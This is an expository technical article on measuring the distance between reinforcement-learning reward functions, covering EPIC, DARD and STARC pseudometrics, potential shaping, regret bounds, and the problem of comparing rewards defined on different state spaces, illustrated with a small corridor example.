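# Comparing reward functions that are defined over different state spaces

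## Why two rewards on different state spaces cannot simply be subtracted

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to every step an agent can take in some model of the world, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects a high total. People who build such systems often have two reward functions for the same intended task and want to know whether both lead to the same behaviour. Several published distances, including EPIC, DARD and STARC, compare reward functions for this purpose, but all of them assume that both functions score the same steps in the same model.

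*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a small case where that assumption fails. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Suppose it now receives a reward for the five-cell corridor, perhaps written by a programmer or inferred from demonstrations by an algorithm. In a corridor this small, we can check by inspection whether the new reward leads to the same behaviour as the old one. We can't do that with millions of states and a reward stored in a neural network, so a numerical comparison would help.

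### Decision processes, returns and regret

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (the situations the model distinguishes), a set of actions A, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R assigns a number to every transition (s, a, s'), which consists of a state, an action taken in it, and the state that follows.

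A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An agent that follows a policy traces out a path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on, and the discounted return of that path is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so later rewards count for less. The expected return, written J(π) for a policy π, puts all policies in order, and a policy at the top of that order is optimal.

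The cells of the four-cell corridor are numbered 1 to 4 from the left, the agent starts in cell 1, and γ = 0.9. Let R₁ be 1 for any step that ends in cell 4 and 0 for any other step. The policy "always right" receives 0 for the first two steps and 1 for every step after that, so its return is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. The policy "always left" has a return of 0.

If a second reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, the regret under R₁ of moving from π₁ to π₂ is the return lost, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Suppose the second reward gives a positive value for standing at the left end. Its best policy from cell 1 is "always left", and the regret under R₁ is the full 8.1. A useful distance between rewards should be small only when such regret is small.

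### Why the raw numbers mislead even on one state space

Multiplying R₁ by 10 makes every return ten times larger and leaves the order of policies unchanged. But if we treat each reward as a list of eight numbers, one for each transition that can happen in the corridor (four cells, two actions), the Euclidean distance between R₁ and 10·R₁ is 12.7. The distance between 0.01·R₁ and −0.01·R₁ is only 0.03, although one rewards the agent for reaching the right end and the other penalizes it. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that scaling can make the distance arbitrarily large between rewards with identical policy orderings and arbitrarily small between rewards with opposite ones.

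Potential shaping causes a similar problem and is harder to spot. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward R(s, a, s'), where Φ is any function that assigns each state a number, called its potential. Designers use it to guide an agent toward a distant goal. With potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3 for cells 1 to 4, the corridor's reward changes as follows.

| Step | R₁ | R₁ after shaping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
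| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 4 → 4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 → 3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Euclidean distance between the two columns is 2.4, even though "always right" returns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 1.7 + 0.7 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 8.1, as before. The distance from R₁ to a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good, is only 1.4.

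To see why, write out only the shaping terms along a path, with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the first bracket and a minus sign in the second, so it cancels. γ²Φ(s₂) and the later terms cancel in the same way, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so this changes every policy's return by the same amount. In the corridor, Φ is 0 at cell 1, so the two returns agree. If the agent started in cell 2, its return would be exactly 1 lower under any policy.

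Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that adding any other kind of term may change which policies are optimal, unless one assumes more about the decision process. If one knows the transition probabilities, one can also change the reward without changing which policies are optimal by shifting reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state and action the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this S'-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose a step right from cell 2 succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Raising the reward for success by 0.1 and cutting the reward for the slip by 0.4 leaves the expected reward unchanged. Skalse and Abate proved that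 two rewards in the same environment order all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues build *STARC* on this theorem.

So a sensible distance must be zero between many pairs of rewards that look nothing alike. A pseudometric allows this, whereas a metric is zero only between identical objects. A pseudometric gives every pair a non-negative number d(x, y), with d(x, x) = 0, d(x, y) = d(y, x), and d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) recommends pseudometrics for this reason, and also uses the triangle inequality for cases where querying the true reward takes a lot of resources. One can build a proxy once, within ε of the true reward, and the distance from any learned reward to the true reward is then at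 most its distance to the proxy plus ε.

### What breaks when the state spaces differ

Computing R₁(x) − R₂(x) requires evaluating both rewards at the same transition x. Averaging the difference over many transitions has the same requirement, because each sampled transition goes into both functions. If R₁ is defined on transitions of the four-cell corridor and R₂ on those of the five-cell corridor, no x belongs to both, and the difference is undefined. With physically impossible jumps included, the four-cell reward is a table of 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 numbers and the five-cell reward is a table of 5 × 2 × 5 = 50, and there is no rule for subtracting one from the other.

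The problem also affects the definition of a pseudometric d, which requires both arguments to belong to a single set. Skalse and colleagues first fix S and A, then define the set of all rewards as the functions on S × A × S, so a four-cell reward is not a member of the five-cell set. The harmless changes also differ between the two corridors, because a potential is a list of four numbers on the four-cell corridor and a list of five on the five-cell corridor.

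A change in the transition probabilities alone does not prevent subtraction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that must carry over to environments with different dynamics. Such transfer is hard, but if the states and actions stay the same, the old and new rewards are still defined on the same triples.

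Training a policy on each reward and comparing how the policies behave is an unreliable way to compare the rewards, even on one state space. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A under either ordering, so testing its behaviour reveals no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward.

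Having two state spaces adds another obstacle, because a policy is itself a function of states. Even if both agents are in the same physical corridor, scoring the five-cell agent with R₁ requires deciding which of R₁'s four cells each of the agent's positions counts as. Such a decision is a correspondence, a claim about which states or actions of one model stand for which states or actions of the other.

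### Refined, coarsened, relabelled and partly overlapping models

How much a correspondence has to supply depends on how the two models differ.

In a refinement, each old state splits into several new ones. Suppose a new model of the four-cell corridor also records whether a lamp is on, which gives eight states. R₁ carries over if we ignore the lamp. But a new reward function might reward reaching the right end only when the lamp is on, and R₁ doesn't determine whether that is still the same goal.

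A coarsening merges states. The agent in de Blanc's example can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A model with those three states merges cells 2 and 3. It can still represent R₁, but not a reward for arriving in cell 2, because it must assign a single number to "neither end", which covers both cells.

Relabelling is perhaps the easiest case to get wrong, because the subtraction still runs. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a state representation as a labelling of underlying raw states, and notes that many numberings work equally well as long as distinct states get distinct labels. Suppose the four cells are numbered from the right instead of the left, so that the goal cell is now cell 1. The original reward and its renumbered copy are both tables with 32 entries, so a computer can subtract them, but it will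 report a Euclidean distance of 4 between them even though they are the same reward. Comparing them correctly requires the one-to-one map between the labels. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines two decision processes as comparable only if a one-to-one map links their state-action pairs.

Models can also overlap partially. Suppose one robot's map covers rooms 1 to 4 of a building and another's covers rooms 3 to 6. The rewards can be subtracted for steps between rooms 3 and 4, which are on both maps. The difference may well be zero for those steps, even though the second reward gives five times as much for reaching room 6, which is not on the first robot's map.

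The five-cell corridor fits none of these descriptions neatly. Its ends plausibly match the old ends, since they look the same to the agent, but its three middle cells can't be paired one-to-one with the old two. All four descriptions also assume we already know how the models relate. From the two sets of states alone, we can't tell whether one world is a relabelling of the other or an unrelated world of the same size.

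### Ontological crises

Much of the interest in this problem comes from agents that learn. In this literature, an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. De Blanc says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its ontology but its goal still refers to the old one. In his larger example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at some temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, its goal is no longer defined.

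The goal could instead be defined over the agent's raw sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and sensory input is only a proxy for it that the agent might manipulate. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list ontological crises among the open problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment. They also give a reason to be somewhat less worried, which is that human values seem to concern high-level things such as tables and chairs, so people keep their values when their theory of physics changes. They leave open what happens when the high-level model itself changes.

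De Blanc proposes translating the goal by searching for a map from the new model to the old. On the corridor, this procedure gives a value of 1 to the right-hand cell and 0 to the rest, and he accepts the result because it agrees with intuition. That test is reasonable for a corridor, but for a larger model somebody has to judge the translated goal without being able to see the right answer. A distance between rewards on two state spaces would be useful there.

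The same need arises without any crisis. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests that learned rewards might generalise across robot platforms with similar tasks. Two robots with different bodies, however, will usually have different states. *BIFROST* (2026), a method for moving robot policies from simulation to reality, maps observations from both settings into one shared space and predicts reward from that space. It learns the space from paired data, which supplies the correspondence.

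Theory can sometimes guarantee that a correspondence exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make identical predictions about shared observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves that one agent can be sure its variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's may be, exactly when the observations are independent of each other given its variable and each observation alone determines that variable. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions when the observations are of well-separated chunks of the gas. The result requires shared observations, and a goal may depend on variables that fail the conditions.

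### Couplings

A correspondence can be probabilistic, and the standard tool for this is a coupling. Given a probability distribution μ on a set X and another, ν, on a set Y, a coupling is a joint distribution κ on pairs (x, y) whose sum over y is μ and whose sum over x is ν. X and Y can be entirely different sets. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) illustrates this with a freight table whose rows are factories and whose columns are cities. Each row must add up to what that factory produces, and each column to what that city demands.

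For the corridors, let X be the eight possible transitions of the four-cell model and Y the ten of the five-cell model, with each transition equally likely within its model. Two of the eight transitions in X (25%) and two of the ten in Y (20%) finish in the rightmost cell. Grouping the transitions by whether they finish there gives a two-by-two table with one free number, t.

| | Five cells: ends at right end | Five cells: ends elsewhere | Total |
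| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four cells: ends at right end | t | 0.25 − t | 0.25 |
| Four cells: ends elsewhere | 0.20 − t | 0.55 + t | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

Any t from 0 to 0.20 gives a valid coupling. Given a coupling, we can replace the undefined R₁(x) − R₂(x) by drawing a pair (x, y) from it and comparing R₁(x) with R₂(y). Let R₂, like R₁, equal 1 for arriving at the right end. At t = 0.20, R₁ is 1 whenever R₂ is. At t = 0, the two are never both 1, and they look like rewards for conflicting goals. Drawing x and y independently gives t = 0.05. The rewards and the totals are the same in all three cases, so choosing t requires other information.

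Even with the most favourable choice, t = 0.20, a probability of 0.05 still pairs an arrival at the right end of the short corridor with some other step in the long one, because random steps reach the right end more often in the short corridor. A function that sends each transition of one model to a single transition of the other could not reproduce these distributions, because, as Peyré's textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, a map cannot split mass. Eight probabilities of 1/8 can make ten of 1/10 only if some of them are split.

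## How EPIC, DARD and STARC measure distance on one state space

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare rewards on a single state space, so they can match each transition with itself and don't need to choose a coupling. Their main difficulty is that rewards with very different numbers can order all policies identically. All three therefore begin with canonicalisation, which replaces each reward with a standard representative of the rewards equivalent to it. They then remove differences of scale and measure the distance between the results. The methods differ in which changes to a reward they treat as harmless and which transitions they can use in the calculation.

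### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) as a way to compare rewards without training a policy. It canonicalises potential shaping only. The calculation needs one probability distribution over states and one over actions, and both can be uniform. Let U and U' be two independent draws from the state distribution, and let B be a draw from the action distribution. The canonically shaped reward is

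C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', B, U') − R(s, B, U) − γR(U, B, U')]

where E averages over the draws. R(s, B, U) is the reward for leaving s by a random action and landing in a random state, and R(s', B, U') is the same thing for s'. The last term has the same average for every transition, so it only shifts the result by a constant.

Shaping R with a potential Φ changes each term as follows.

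| Term | Change due to shaping |
| --- | --- |
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', B, U') | γ²Φ(U') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, B, U) | −γΦ(U) + Φ(s) |
| −γR(U, B, U') | −γ²Φ(U') + γΦ(U) |

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the changes add up to zero. This happens for each draw of U and U', so it holds whatever distributions we draw them from.

In the four-cell corridor, shaping raised the reward for stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 from 1 to 1.7. With uniform distributions, the four terms for the shaped reward are 1.7, −1.26, 0.40 and −0.09, which sum to 0.75. For the original reward they are 1, 0.225, −0.25 and −0.225, which also sum to 0.75.

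The last step is to sample transitions from a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts, and compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those transitions. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling and constant shifts don't change ρ, so multiplying a reward by 10 leaves the distance the same.

The distance is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, which is easy to misread as meaning that they are mostly opposed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write reward functions, gives typical distances of 0.65 and 0.74 for random rewards on two suites of simulated robot tasks.

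For the corridor, let the coverage distribution weight the eight possible transitions equally. Canonicalisation then reduces the Pearson distance between R₁ and its shaped version from 0.44 to 0. Now let R_left be 1 for arriving in cell 1 and 0 otherwise. R₁ and R_left are never both 1, but they are both 0 on half of the transitions, so ρ is −1/3 rather than −1, and the EPIC distance is 0.82.

### Rewards that depend only on the arriving state

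R₁ and R_left both have the form R(s, a, s') = r(s'). For such rewards, the canonical formula becomes

r(s') + E[γr(U') − r(U) − γr(U')] = r(s') − E[r(U)]

because the two terms in U' cancel. Canonicalisation only subtracts the mean, and correlation ignores means anyway, so the EPIC distance is just the Pearson distance between the raw rewards.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) published this simplification in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to reward a simulated humanoid for poses such as kneeling, and compared CLIP's scores with human labels. The EPIC distance between the scores and the labels fell smoothly with larger versions of CLIP, but the success rate for teaching the humanoid to kneel jumped from zero with the three smaller versions to 100% with the largest.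 *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses the same simplification to score predicted rewards.

The shortcut works only when both rewards have this form, and shaping removes it. The shaped version of R₁ also depends on the departing cell, which is why the plain Pearson distance above was 0.44. The full formula also handles a reward r(s) for the departing state. Substituting it gives γ(r(s') − E[r(U)]), which is γ times the canonical form of the arrival reward r(s'), and the factor γ doesn't change the correlation either.

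### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a three-by-three grid. Their rewards Sparse and Dense look different, but the distance between them is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped copy of Sparse. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart even though they have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff detours along the top row to stay away from a penalty of 4. Comparing policies trained on the two rewards without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

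"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also reports the EPIC distance between four learned rewards and the true one in a simulated maze. Two were within 0.07 of the true reward, and policies trained on them earned returns of about −5.5, against −5.2 for the true reward. The other two were at 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies earned −27 and −31. There was a similar gap in returns in a second maze where the wall had moved.

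There is also a theorem. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for R_A and R_B, and let D be the EPIC distance. Then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of R_A. The constant K describes how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. At no time step may either policy take a transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. Uniform coverage guarantees that K is at most |S|²|A|, the number of transitions in the table.

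The bound holds for any transition probabilities, but its constants are large. In the corridor K is at most 32. If we take ‖R₁‖₂ to be the root-mean-square reward, 0.5, the bound is 2,560 times D. No policy can lose more than 8.1, so the bound is uninformative until D falls below about 0.003. K is smaller when the coverage distribution is closer to the transitions the policies make, but Skalse and colleagues point out that some of the theory fails if the coverage distribution differs from the distributions used for canonicalisation. The theorem is therefore more useful for proving that regret goes to zero as the distance does than for predicting the loss from a measured distance such as 0.2.

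The result also depends on which transitions we sample. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the sample omits many transitions.

### DARD

EPIC's canonical reward uses transitions that can't happen. In the corridor, it includes the reward for jumping from cell 4 to cell 1. R₁ has a sensible value there because we wrote a rule that covers every jump. A neural network trained on real movements has no training data for such a jump and may output anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

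Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), keeps the shape of the EPIC formula and changes where U and U' come from:

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', B, U') − R(s, B, U) − γR(U, B, U')]

In DARD, U is a state that follows s when the agent takes the random action B, and U' is a state that follows s' under B. Both come from a transition model T of the environment, which can be learned. Shaping cancels just as it does in the table for EPIC. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, again over a coverage distribution.

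R(s, B, U) and R(s', B, U') now concern real transitions. R(U, B, U') may not, because U follows s and U' follows s', and it may be impossible to get from U to U' in one step. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this problem. U and U' are at least close together, though. In a corridor of a thousand cells, EPIC's formula includes jumps of several hundred cells, while DARD's never includes a jump of more than three.

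They tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must touch a target. They trained one reward by regression on a shaped copy of the true reward and another from preferences between pairs of trajectories. The distances below are to the true reward, with coverage from a policy that acts at random. The returns come from policies trained on the learned rewards.

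| Environment and learned reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rates the regression reward as no better than an unrelated one, although the regression reward trains a good policy. In Reacher, EPIC puts the two rewards in the wrong order. A control experiment supports the explanation. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression model on randomly paired states, which include impossible jumps, its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls dropped from 0.690 to 0.014. DARD gets both orderings right, but its distances for the two Reacher rewards differ by only 0.014, even though one trained a successful policy and the other's policy earned less than half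 as much.

### Weaknesses of DARD

For a reward r(s'), the terms in U' cancel again and DARD's formula becomes r(s') − E[r(U)]. Here U follows s, so DARD subtracts the average reward over the states the agent could have reached from s, whereas EPIC subtracts the average over all states. In the corridor, the transformed R₁ is 0.5 for a step right from cell 3 or 4, −0.5 for a step left from either, and 0 everywhere else. The transformed R_left is non-zero only for steps from cells 1 and 2. The two are uncorrelated, so the DARD distance is 0.71, the same as for unrelated rewards, even though the goals are at opposite ends.

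This also helps explain a limitation that Wulfe and colleagues report. When time steps are short and the reward is smooth, such as the negative distance to a goal, all the states within reach have almost the same reward. The subtraction then removes nearly all of the reward, and noise in the learned reward dominates what is left.

Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD on more theoretical grounds. The term R(U, B, U') depends on s and s' jointly, which no shaping term can do, so the transformed reward isn't in general a shaped version of the original. They also note that DARD was introduced without a regret bound. They leave open whether the transformed reward always orders policies in the same way as the original, but in the corridor it doesn't. Under R₁, "always left" and a policy that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 both return 0. Under the transformed reward, "always left" still returns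 0, but the shuttling policy receives 0.5 every time it steps back from cell 3.

They then give a counterexample with three states, in which every action leads from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃ and from s₃ back to s₁. Two reward functions are both 0 on these transitions, but on impossible transitions one gives 1 for action a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the other does the reverse. Every policy gets zero reward under both functions, so they rank policies the same way, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

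This depends on how we read the definition. Skalse and colleagues draw s and s' independently for the comparison, which includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues sample transitions that occur in the environment. For the transition from s₁ to s₂, U is then s₂ and U' is s₃, so every reward in the formula belongs to a possible transition and equals 0. The same is true of the other two transitions, so both transformed rewards are zero on all three and their correlation is undefined.

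The underlying criticism still holds, because the corridor is a counterexample under either reading. For the real step from cell 2 to cell 3, when B is "left", U is cell 1 and U' is cell 2. The formula therefore uses the reward for moving left from cell 1 and arriving in cell 2, which can't happen. Changing that value in R₁ produces a reward function at a positive DARD distance from R₁ without affecting the return of any policy.

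### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances whose canonicalisation removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping. In a deterministic environment, S'-redistribution means changing the rewards of transitions that never happen.

Skalse and colleagues build a STARC metric from three parts:

- a canonicalisation function c, which must be linear, must change a reward only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and must give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways;
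- a norm n, meaning a measure of a vector's size, by which we divide c(R) unless c(R) is zero;
- an admissible metric m, meaning one that stays within constant factors of some norm, which measures the distance between the two normalised rewards.

Their main example of a canonicalisation function is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. It uses a fixed reference policy, for instance one that acts at random. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under that policy and the reward R. Then

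c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, U) + γV(U)] − V(s)

where U follows s and a according to the true transition probabilities. Averaging over U removes S'-redistribution, and the result no longer depends on s'. Shaping R by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), since shaping changes every return from s by that amount. So R gains γΦ(U) − Φ(s), while γV(U) − V(s) loses exactly the same quantity. What remains is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is to take it once and then follow the reference policy than to follow the reference policy from the start. Estimating it takes only samples from the environment.

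For R₁ in the corridor, with a random reference policy, VAL gives a step right the values 0.17, 0.55, 1.05 and 0.67 in cells 1 to 4, and a step left the same values with a minus sign. DARD's transformed reward was zero in cells 1 and 2, but VAL's is nonzero there because V reflects the distant goal even in those cells. For R_left, the values run in the opposite order with opposite signs. With the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) for both n and m, the STARC distance between R₁ and R_left is 1.86 out of a possible 2. Halving it puts it on the same scale as the Pearson distance.

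| Distance between R₁ and R_left | Value |
| --- | --- |
| EPIC | 0.82 |
| DARD | 0.71 |
| STARC with VAL, halved | 0.93 |

When the agent starts in cell 1, the best policy for R_left is the worst policy for R₁, so we want a distance close to 1.

### Soundness, completeness and uniqueness

Skalse and colleagues call a pseudometric d sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. More exactly, there must be a constant k such that, whenever R_B ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

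J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ k · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(R_A, R_B)

The factor max J_A − min J_A is the gap between the best and the worst expected return under R_A, so the inequality limits the loss as a share of that gap. It applies to any pair of policies, whereas the original EPIC bound applies only to optimal policies.

A pseudometric is complete if a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant such that, for any rewards R_A and R_B at distance d, we can find two policies where R_B ranks the second at least as high as the first, but switching from the first to the second loses return under R_A. This loss must be at least the constant times d times the gap between the highest and lowest returns possible under R_A. Without completeness, two rewards could be far apart even though using one in place of the other would lose very little return.

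Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC metric has both properties, and that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards order all policies identically. They also proved that any two pseudometrics with both properties are equivalent up to constant factors, meaning that each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. For this reason, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls a STARC metric the "right" way to measure the difference between rewards. But a STARC metric is less unique than "right" implies, because the constants can be large and two equivalent metrics can rank the same pairs of rewards differently.

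EPIC has neither property. The proof that it isn't complete uses two rewards that are zero except for action a₁ in state s₁. One gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and a small positive amount ε if it moves to s₂, and the other gives ε for staying and 1 for moving. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the expected reward is positive for a₁ in s₁ and zero for everything else under both rewards. They therefore rank policies the same way in every environment, but they differ by more than shaping and scaling, so the EPIC distance between them is positive.

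### Rewards as directions

These results have a geometric interpretation. A policy's occupancy measure is a list of the expected number of times the policy takes each transition, with later visits discounted. For "always right" in the corridor, the entries are 1 for the step from cell 1 to cell 2, 0.9 for the next step, 0.81 for the step into cell 4, 7.29 for staying there and 0 for everything else. Multiplying each entry by the reward of its transition and adding the products gives the expected return, which for R₁ is 0.81 + 7.29 = 8.1.

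We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per transition, 32 for the corridor. The points for all policies form a flat-sided solid with only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is 4 in the corridor. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in that direction. Only the part of the direction that runs along the solid can make one policy's return differ from another's. Of the other 28 dimensions, 24 correspond to rewards for impossible transitions and 4 to shaping.

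Canonicalisation removes those 28 dimensions and normalisation removes length, which leaves only a direction. If two rewards point in almost the same direction along the solid, a policy that scores well on one can't do very badly on the other. The worst possible loss grows with the angle between them. Every STARC metric equals this angle up to constant factors.

### How well the distances predict regret

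Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, made by combining different canonicalisations, norms and metrics. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they also included rewards between the two members of each pair. For every pair they computed the regret of optimising one reward when the other is correct, as a fraction of the range of returns, and averaged the two directions. They then measured how well each pseudometric correlated with regret.

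| Canonicalisation | L2 norm for n and m | L1 norm for n and m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL (a STARC metric) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values. The L2 column corresponds to EPIC and DARD as first published. With the same n and m, VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 cases. But the norm also matters. The VAL metrics that included normalisation scored between 0.707 and 0.873, although all of them are STARC metrics and therefore equivalent in theory. One version of EPIC with unsuitable norms scored 0.052. The best score, 0.876, came from a distance that removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, and so isn't a STARC metric. Its final step weights transitions by their probability, which may have a similar effect to removing S'-redistribution.

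The set-up probably favoured VAL somewhat. The random rewards assigned an independent number to every transition, including impossible ones, so much of the difference between two rewards was S'-redistribution, which EPIC and DARD do not remove. Rewards that people write for robots tend to be more regular.

Skalse and colleagues also tested a VAL-based metric in the continuous Reacher environment, estimating it from samples. The estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy of it (the correct value is 0), 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The order is right, but noise inflates the estimates, so only comparisons between them are informative.

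In practice the link can be much weaker. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards written by language models were at EPIC distances of roughly 0.2 to 0.45 from the reference reward that came with each task, much closer than random rewards. Within that range, distance hardly predicted benchmark score, with pooled rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on the two suites. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the score was usually something other than return under the reference reward, such as the share of episodes in which the robot succeeded. Training was also limited to a million steps, so a reward that was easy to learn from could score higher than one closer to the reference.

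### Which regret matters

EPIC's regret bound contains ‖R_A‖₂, the size of the reward table, while the definition of soundness uses the range of returns that policies can achieve. Skalse and colleagues argue that only the range matters in practice, because a loss is serious if it is most of what the agent could have gained.

In the corridor, R₁ and −R₁ order policies in opposite ways, and the EPIC distance between them is 1. Adding 1,000 to both rewards for choosing "left" in cell 1 and landing in cell 4 changes no return, because this transition never happens. The two rewards therefore still order policies in opposite ways. But with uniform coverage over all 32 transitions, the large shared number dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance falls to about 0.0025. The EPIC bound still holds only because ‖R_A‖₂ is now very large. Skalse and colleagues use the same construction to prove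 that EPIC isn't sound in any environment.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for cases where nobody knows the transition probabilities of the environment in which the reward will be used. If the jump were possible there, both rewards would assign it a far higher value than anything else, so they would lead to similar behaviour. Gleave and colleagues also argue that no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is zero.

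Skalse and colleagues reply that one can use the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used, or samples from it. This is convincing when such an environment exists and we can sample from it, and a STARC metric is then the better choice. When the reward has to work in environments that nobody has specified, a STARC distance computed in one of them gives no guarantee about the others, while EPIC's weaker bound still applies. The disagreement between the two papers, which share Gleave as an author, is more about purpose than mathematics.

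### Where the formulas assume one set of states and actions

The formulas rely on a shared set of states and actions in the following places.

| Place in the calculation | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Drawing U, U' and B (EPIC) | One distribution over states and one over actions serve both rewards |
| The transition model T (DARD) | One model supplies the next states for both rewards |
| The function c and the reference policy (STARC with VAL) | The same function, policy and transition probabilities apply to both rewards |
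| The correlation ρ (EPIC and DARD) | Each sampled (s, a, s') is a valid input to both canonical rewards |
| The metric m (STARC) | Both normalised rewards are lists with one entry for each transition of the same model |
| J_A and J_B in the regret bounds | The same policy has a return under both rewards |

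## Which steps need a common state space, and what a coupling supplies

Much of the calculation can be done separately for each reward. EPIC's canonical reward for the four-cell corridor needs a probability distribution over four cells, and the one for the five-cell corridor needs a distribution over five. Neither calculation uses the other corridor. DARD can likewise use a separate transition model for each reward, and VAL a separate reference policy. Scaling also uses only one model at a time. The formula needs pairs of transitions, one from each model, only when it multiplies or subtracts the canonical rewards.

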